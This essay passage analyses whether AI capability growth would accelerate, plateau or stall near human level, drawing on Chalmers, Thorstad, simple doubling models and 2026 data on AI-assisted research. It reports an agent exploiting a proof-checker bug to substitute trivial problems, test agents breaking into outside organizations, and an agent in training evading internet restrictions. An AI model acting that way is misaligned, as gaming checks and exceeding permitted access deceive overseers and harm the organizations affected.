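The objection that humans are too ordinary to be a tipping point counts against this idea as well as against a plateau. The usual answer is an argument from 1965 by the statistician I. J. Good, which Chalmers quotes at the start of his paper. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. Humans matter in this argument only because they do the research now, so their ability affects when machines could take over that work but not how capable machines could become.

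Walsh replies that this argument assumes what it is supposed to prove, that people are intelligent enough to design a machine intelligent enough to set off runaway growth. His reply is only half convincing. Human researchers improve AI every year, so AI that matched them at the whole job could improve it too, but the improvements wouldn't necessarily come faster and faster. Walsh also distinguishes being good at a task from being good at getting better at it. By 2016 deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, but no speech recognizer had improved deep learning. That example supports his distinction less well now that AI companies use their models to write code and run experiments for the next ones.

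Replacing human researchers with AI would remove one limit on progress, the shortage of trained people. Chipmakers have kept up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, only by employing about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s, and training that many people takes years. Genewein and colleagues estimate that a company could run 20 times as many AI researchers within hours if it took chips from other work, or within weeks if it had to install new ones.

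There is also an arithmetical reason to expect a change near human level. Suppose AI does a share $f$ of research work in no time at all, and people do the rest at their old speed. Research then goes

$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

times as fast. If AI does half the work, research is twice as fast. At 90 percent it is 10 times as fast, and at 99 percent it is 100 times as fast. So most of the gain comes with the last few tasks, when AI has caught up with people at nearly everything the job involves. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, uses the same arithmetic to argue that a single slow component can hold up the whole process. Both conclusions are right, and which one matters more depends on whether the last few tasks are ones that AI can learn or ones like waiting for an experiment to finish.

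This partly answers the objection by giving a reason, unrelated to human vanity, why the pace might change when AI catches up with people. But the pace depends on AI's skill at AI research rather than its general intelligence, and AI could have that skill while still being very bad at looking after a patient. Burtsev (2026) goes further in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. In his model, AI progress becomes self-reinforcing when each gain in ability adds more to research productivity than the growing difficulty of research takes away. That can happen at any level of intelligence, and it depends as much on how well a company checks and uses AI's contributions as on how intelligent the AI is.

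### How long each doubling takes

A simple model shows what the pace depends on. Suppose that each doubling of AI's capability requires $g$ times as much research as the last, because the easy improvements come first. Suppose also that each doubling makes research $s$ times as fast, because better AI helps with it. Each doubling then takes $g/s$ times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the results are:

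| | $g$ | $s$ | First three doublings | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research gets harder faster than AI helps | 2 | 1.5 | 12, 16 and 21 months | about 50 years |
| The two effects cancel | 2 | 2 | 12, 12 and 12 months | 10 years |
| AI helps faster than research gets harder | 1.5 | 2 | 12, 9 and 7 months | just under 4 years |

In the first row, the times grow by a third with every doubling, but progress never ends. A century is enough for 12 doublings. In the last row, the times shrink by a quarter, and all the doublings there could ever be fit into

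$$\frac{12}{1-0.75} = 48 \text{ months}$$

so capability would become infinite after four years. No physical system can do that, which means the ratio would have to change before then.

Human level comes into the model through $s$. Suppose $g$ is 1.5 and AI doesn't help with research, but companies hire enough people to make $s$ equal to 1.2. Each doubling then takes a quarter longer than the last. If AI takes over the research and raises $s$ to 2, each doubling takes a quarter less time than the last, so human level is a tipping point. But if $g$ is 3, the same takeover only makes progress slow down less quickly, with each doubling taking 1.5 times as long as the last instead of 2.5 times, so there would be no explosion even if AI matched every human researcher.

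Neither number is likely to stay the same for long. If $g$ starts at 1.5 and rises by 10 percent with each doubling while $s$ stays at 2, the doublings take about 12, 9, 7, 7, 7, 7, 9, 12 and 17 months. Progress speeds up, levels off and then slows. Burtsev gets the same pattern from a model in which research becomes ever harder as a particular approach nears its limit. Thorstad points out that world population followed a similar course. A famous model from 1960 extrapolated the accelerating growth of the time and predicted an infinite population by 2026. But AI can still improve a great deal before progress slows. In the example, capability grows 256-fold before any doubling takes longer than the first.

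The model also leaves out the time it takes to build each new AI. In Burtsev's model, a gain can multiply only once per development cycle. If each gain leads to one 1.5 times as large in the next system, and a new system takes six months to build, the extra progress grows by at most half every six months. Making the researchers a thousand times faster wouldn't change this limit unless it also shortened the cycle.

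### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers's argument that AI will go from somewhat above human level to far above it requires something like the last two rows of the table. It rests on his proportionality thesis, that skill at designing AI grows at least in proportion to intelligence. In the model, this roughly means that $s$ always keeps up with $g$.

His evidence is a comparison between the computing pioneer Alan Turing and an average human. He says a small difference in ability led to a large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average human designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that the same relationship will hold through many rounds of improvement. The example also conflates intelligence with skill at design.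 Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. These objections seem correct, and they leave the thesis with very little support, though they don't show that it is false.

Chalmers himself considers how self-improvement could level off. A 10 percent increase in intelligence might yield only a 5 percent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Compounded, these increases would never total more than about 21 percent. If self-improvement began when AI reached human level, this would explain a plateau near that level. But the plateau would last only if other sources of progress also ran out. Human researchers and growing supplies of chips would have brought AI to human level before it could help much, and they could continue to drive progress afterward.

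Thorstad's case against rapid growth doesn't rest on refuting Chalmers. He gives evidence that research generally becomes less productive as the easy ideas run out:

- American regulators approved over 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation.
- Rich countries spent over 60 percent more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent.
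- Research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014.

He argues that this comes from the problems rather than the researchers, so AI researchers would face it too. That is probably true, but it shows only that $g$ is greater than 1. The figure for chips covers about 21 doublings, which gives a $g$ of only 1.14 per doubling. If improving AI were like improving chips, progress would accelerate as long as each doubling made research more than 14 percent faster.

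The comparison with chips is much less encouraging if progress is measured by intelligence rather than transistor count, as Thorstad also points out. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. If it took ten doublings of hardware to double AI's capability once, $g$ for capability would be nearly 4. Whether progress speeds up or slows down therefore depends heavily on how much intelligence better inputs produce and on what counts as twice as much intelligence.

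In Bostrom's more detailed model, intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, the two effects cancel, as in the middle row of the table. To get an explosion, Bostrom supposes that recalcitrance *falls* as intelligence rises, so that doubling intelligence halves the difficulty of each further gain. He supports this with Moore's law, assuming that roughly constant effort sustained it. Thorstad, in the 2022 version of *Against the singularity hypothesis*, points out that the effort rose 18-fold, so the history of chips is evidence that recalcitrance increases.

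These arguments count against an explosion, but AI could still pass the best humans at a steady pace. Thorstad is willing to grant that AI may come close to human intelligence, and says that diminishing returns may be no great threat to research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. He disputes the claim that AI will quickly become hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as people.

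### Evidence from 2026

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to put numbers on the feedback loop. They call acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. Their condition is that the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

$$r \times u \times q > 1$$

Here $r$ is how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort, $u$ is how much a gain in AI's capability adds to research effort, and $q$ is how much better algorithms add to capability. $r$ is estimated at about 1, because both the efficiency of algorithms and the main research inputs have roughly tripled each year. $q$ is estimated at about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Progress therefore becomes self-sustaining if $u$ is at least $1/6.5$,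 or about 0.15, which means that an AI one point higher on the index makes research at least 15 percent more productive. For scale, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above the previous version, Opus 4.7.

Nobody has measured $u$ directly. For a rough estimate, the authors use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. In early 2025, when the best Claude model scored 16 points lower than Opus 4.8, studies had found no clear gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point ($1.09^{16} \approx 4$), which is below the threshold. Reaching 15 percent per point would have required a gain of about ninefold. The fourfold figure is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high, so $u$ is probably lower still.

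The threshold is uncertain too, so the result is less secure than it sounds. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.5 times a year for small models to 10 times a year. If the true figure were 2.5, one estimate for the largest models, the threshold would rise to about 18 percent. If it were 10, $r$ would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7 percent, below their estimate of 9 percent. They also expect $u$ to be rising, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. Their calculation gives a reason to doubt that a self-sustaining acceleration had begun by September 2026, but it is little evidence against one beginning later.

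According to Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, Claude led under 1 percent of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 percent in August, under human supervision. These figures are also self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. Yet in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

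The two findings are compatible. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would be only $1/0.74$, or 1.35, times as fast. An improvement of that size could easily go unnoticed for a few months, especially if better research takes time to show up in a finished model. The lack of a visible speedup is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if AI did 95 percent of the work.

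An independent test gives more reason for doubt about the remaining work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. Two papers are a small sample, and reviewers also reject many papers written by people. Still, the result fits the view that AI has taken over the parts of research that are easy to check, while people remain better at judging which results are worth having.

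The broadest measure of pace is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since 2024 the best score has risen by roughly 14 to 16 points a year, which is faster than before, but there is no sign of further acceleration up to the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Meanwhile, the leading companies' staff grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. So AI's help with research and the extra investment have together been only just enough to keep progress steady on this index. If investment stopped growing, we should expect progress to slow.

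Measurements at a single company could miss part of the loop. Burtsev shows that progress can be self-amplifying across several AI companies even if it isn't within any one of them. Suppose each improvement at one company leads to 0.7 further improvements there and, through published papers and shared tools, 0.5 at a rival. If the rival's improvements have the same effects, each improvement leads to 1.2 more in total, so the process grows even though it would fade within either company alone.

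AI research might also speed up without making AI much better at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making an algorithm run faster, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. Suppose training a model has two stages that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that stage's computing needs to zero, the total would fall only by half, and the speed-up would end there. They consider an acceleration in narrow abilities more likely in the near term than one in broad abilities. A narrow acceleration would make AI's abilities even more uneven than they are now.

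### Which frictions are tied to human level

A general slowdown would keep AI near human level only if it came at the right time. Genewein and colleagues list seven frictions that could slow or stop progress after AGI, along with what might overcome each. They don't sort the frictions by where they would take effect, so the middle column of this table is an interpretation.

| Friction | Where it would take effect | What might overcome it |
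|---|---|---|
| Good data runs out | Partly near human level, since people produce much of the data | Simulations and data that AI generates |
| Money, energy and chips run short | Any level | Income from AI, greater efficiency |
| Neural networks turn out to be insufficient | Any level, perhaps below human level | New methods |
| Research gets harder | Any level | AI researchers |
| AI can't form new concepts (the "abstraction barrier") | Near the limits of human knowledge | Learning from the physical world, large groups of AIs |
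| Nobody can evaluate AI's progress | Near and above the best humans | AI that helps to evaluate AI |
| People slow AI down deliberately | Wherever AI becomes alarming | Competition between companies and countries |

The frictions that could appear at any level might slow AI down a great deal, but the coincidence argument applies fully to them, as it does to any obstacle unrelated to humans. The abstraction barrier, the evaluation problem and deliberate slowdowns are better candidates for a common cause. Data bottlenecks partly belong in this group, for the reasons given earlier.

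Alexander Lerchner, one of the DeepMind authors, proposed the abstraction barrier as a hypothesis. Today's AI learns mainly from human writing, in which people have already turned the world into concepts such as force and cause. It may be very good at combining these concepts but unable to come up with new ones. The authors imagine training a modern model on as much text as today, but with only the science from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model would reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics.

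No individual physicist of that time would have managed it either. It took centuries of work by many people, with better instruments in each generation. The thought experiment therefore suggests that AI might stop at the limits of a civilization's concepts, well beyond what any one person can do with them. A system that could use every existing concept as skillfully as the leading expert in each field would already be above the human range. If new concepts require experiments, the barrier slows AI to the speed of experimental science rather than halting it.

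The evaluation problem seems more serious. As with human judges, it does get harder near the top of the human range to tell whether a change has made AI better in general. AI can also learn to beat the test instead of doing the task. In one study that Genewein and colleagues describe, researchers had a group of AI agents prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Other agents objected, tried to alert the organizers and finally staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating.

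Here the checker was faulty even though mathematics is the easiest kind of work to check. A company that used AI to improve AI at full speed might build thousands of such errors into its next model before anyone noticed. But a faulty checker can accept wrong answers whatever the AI's level of ability, and developers can fix bugs when they find them. The evaluation problem is a reason to expect slower and less reliable progress above human level. It would stop progress for good only if people and AI together never found better ways to measure that progress.

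### If computing power stops growing

Growth in computing power might stop while AI is near human level. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power has been growing about tenfold a year. This combines a 1.5-fold improvement in the computing power a dollar buys, a 2.5-fold increase in spending and a 3-fold improvement in algorithms. Spending can't keep growing at that rate for long. If it started at 1 percent of the world economy and grew 2.5-fold a year, it would exceed today's entire world economy in just over five years.

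The longer AI stays near human level, the less of a coincidence it would be if spending stopped growing during that time. Suppose spending is equally likely to stop growing in any of the next 20 years, and AI is in the human range for 5 of them. The chance of an overlap is then 25 percent, even if the two events have no common cause. If AI is in the range for 15 of those years, as the slower crossings in games suggest it might be, the chance is 75 percent. The two events may also be connected. Investors are spending so much now partly because they expect AI to replace skilled labor soon. If human-level AI earned less than they hoped, they might stop increasing their spending then, but if it earned a lot, the income could pay for further growth.

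The end of growth in spending wouldn't end progress by itself. Chips and algorithms could go on improving, and together they would still multiply effective computing power about 4.5-fold a year at the current rates. That rate might not last, however, because some algorithms only become useful with more computing power. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, capability is

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

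where $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is the computing power used for training. If $T$ stops at 100, capability rises with better algorithms until $A$ also reaches 100. It then stays at 10,000 however good the algorithms become. The authors offer a more hopeful possibility too, that researchers have concentrated on algorithms for large computers only because their computers kept growing. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have a reason to look for algorithms that use it better.

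A shortage of computing power could easily slow progress near human level, perhaps for a long time. It is much less likely to stop progress permanently, because that would require chips to stop improving, algorithms to reach their limit, and the economy to stop growing enough to pay for more computing power.

### Stopping on purpose

Of the frictions, a deliberate halt is the most clearly connected to human level. Passwords, laboratory security and laws against fraud are designed to protect people from other people, so they tend to work against attackers of ordinary human ability. An AI that could find software flaws as well as the best hackers and run in thousands of copies might get past many of these defenses at once. Systems may therefore become dangerous at about the level where they rival human experts, which is when people would have the strongest reason to stop. This would be a common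 cause in the full sense, because if humans were smarter, their defenses would presumably be better and the dangerous level would be higher.

Two AI companies paused some of their training in 2026 after incidents involving their own models. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. In September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in tests. After Anthropic's models broke into three organizations during tests, the company stopped external hacking tests and paused some riskier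 kinds of training for several weeks.

That September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators, but President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

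These pauses show that companies will slow down somewhat when their systems frighten them, but they are weak evidence for a lasting stop. Most were short. OpenAI restarted its largest run on August 28 and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. When it announced the broader pause in September, it said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. A pause meant to fix a problem can end once the problem is fixed, and it may even allow AI to go further afterward, since a company with better safeguards can risk building more capable systems. Amodei's title also calls for a slower pace rather than an end point.

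A company that stops while its rivals continue gives up its lead without halting AI. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped an earlier promise to pause, saying it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Genewein and colleagues expect military and economic rivalry to put similar pressure on countries. Public opposition pushes the other way. Cunningham and colleagues report that local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. But canceling a data center limits computing power regardless of the level AI has reached, and the developer may build it elsewhere.

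To keep AI at human level permanently, governments would need an agreement that covered every capable developer and never lapsed. An agreement with a 10 percent chance of breaking down each year would have about a 12 percent chance of lasting 20 years ($0.9^{20}$). Enforcing it would also become harder over time. At the rate of improvement that Genewein and colleagues consider conservative, computing work that costs $1 billion today would cost a little under $1,000 in ten years. A ban on training large models would then have to cover buyers of ordinary computers, unless it had also stopped improvements in chips and algorithms.
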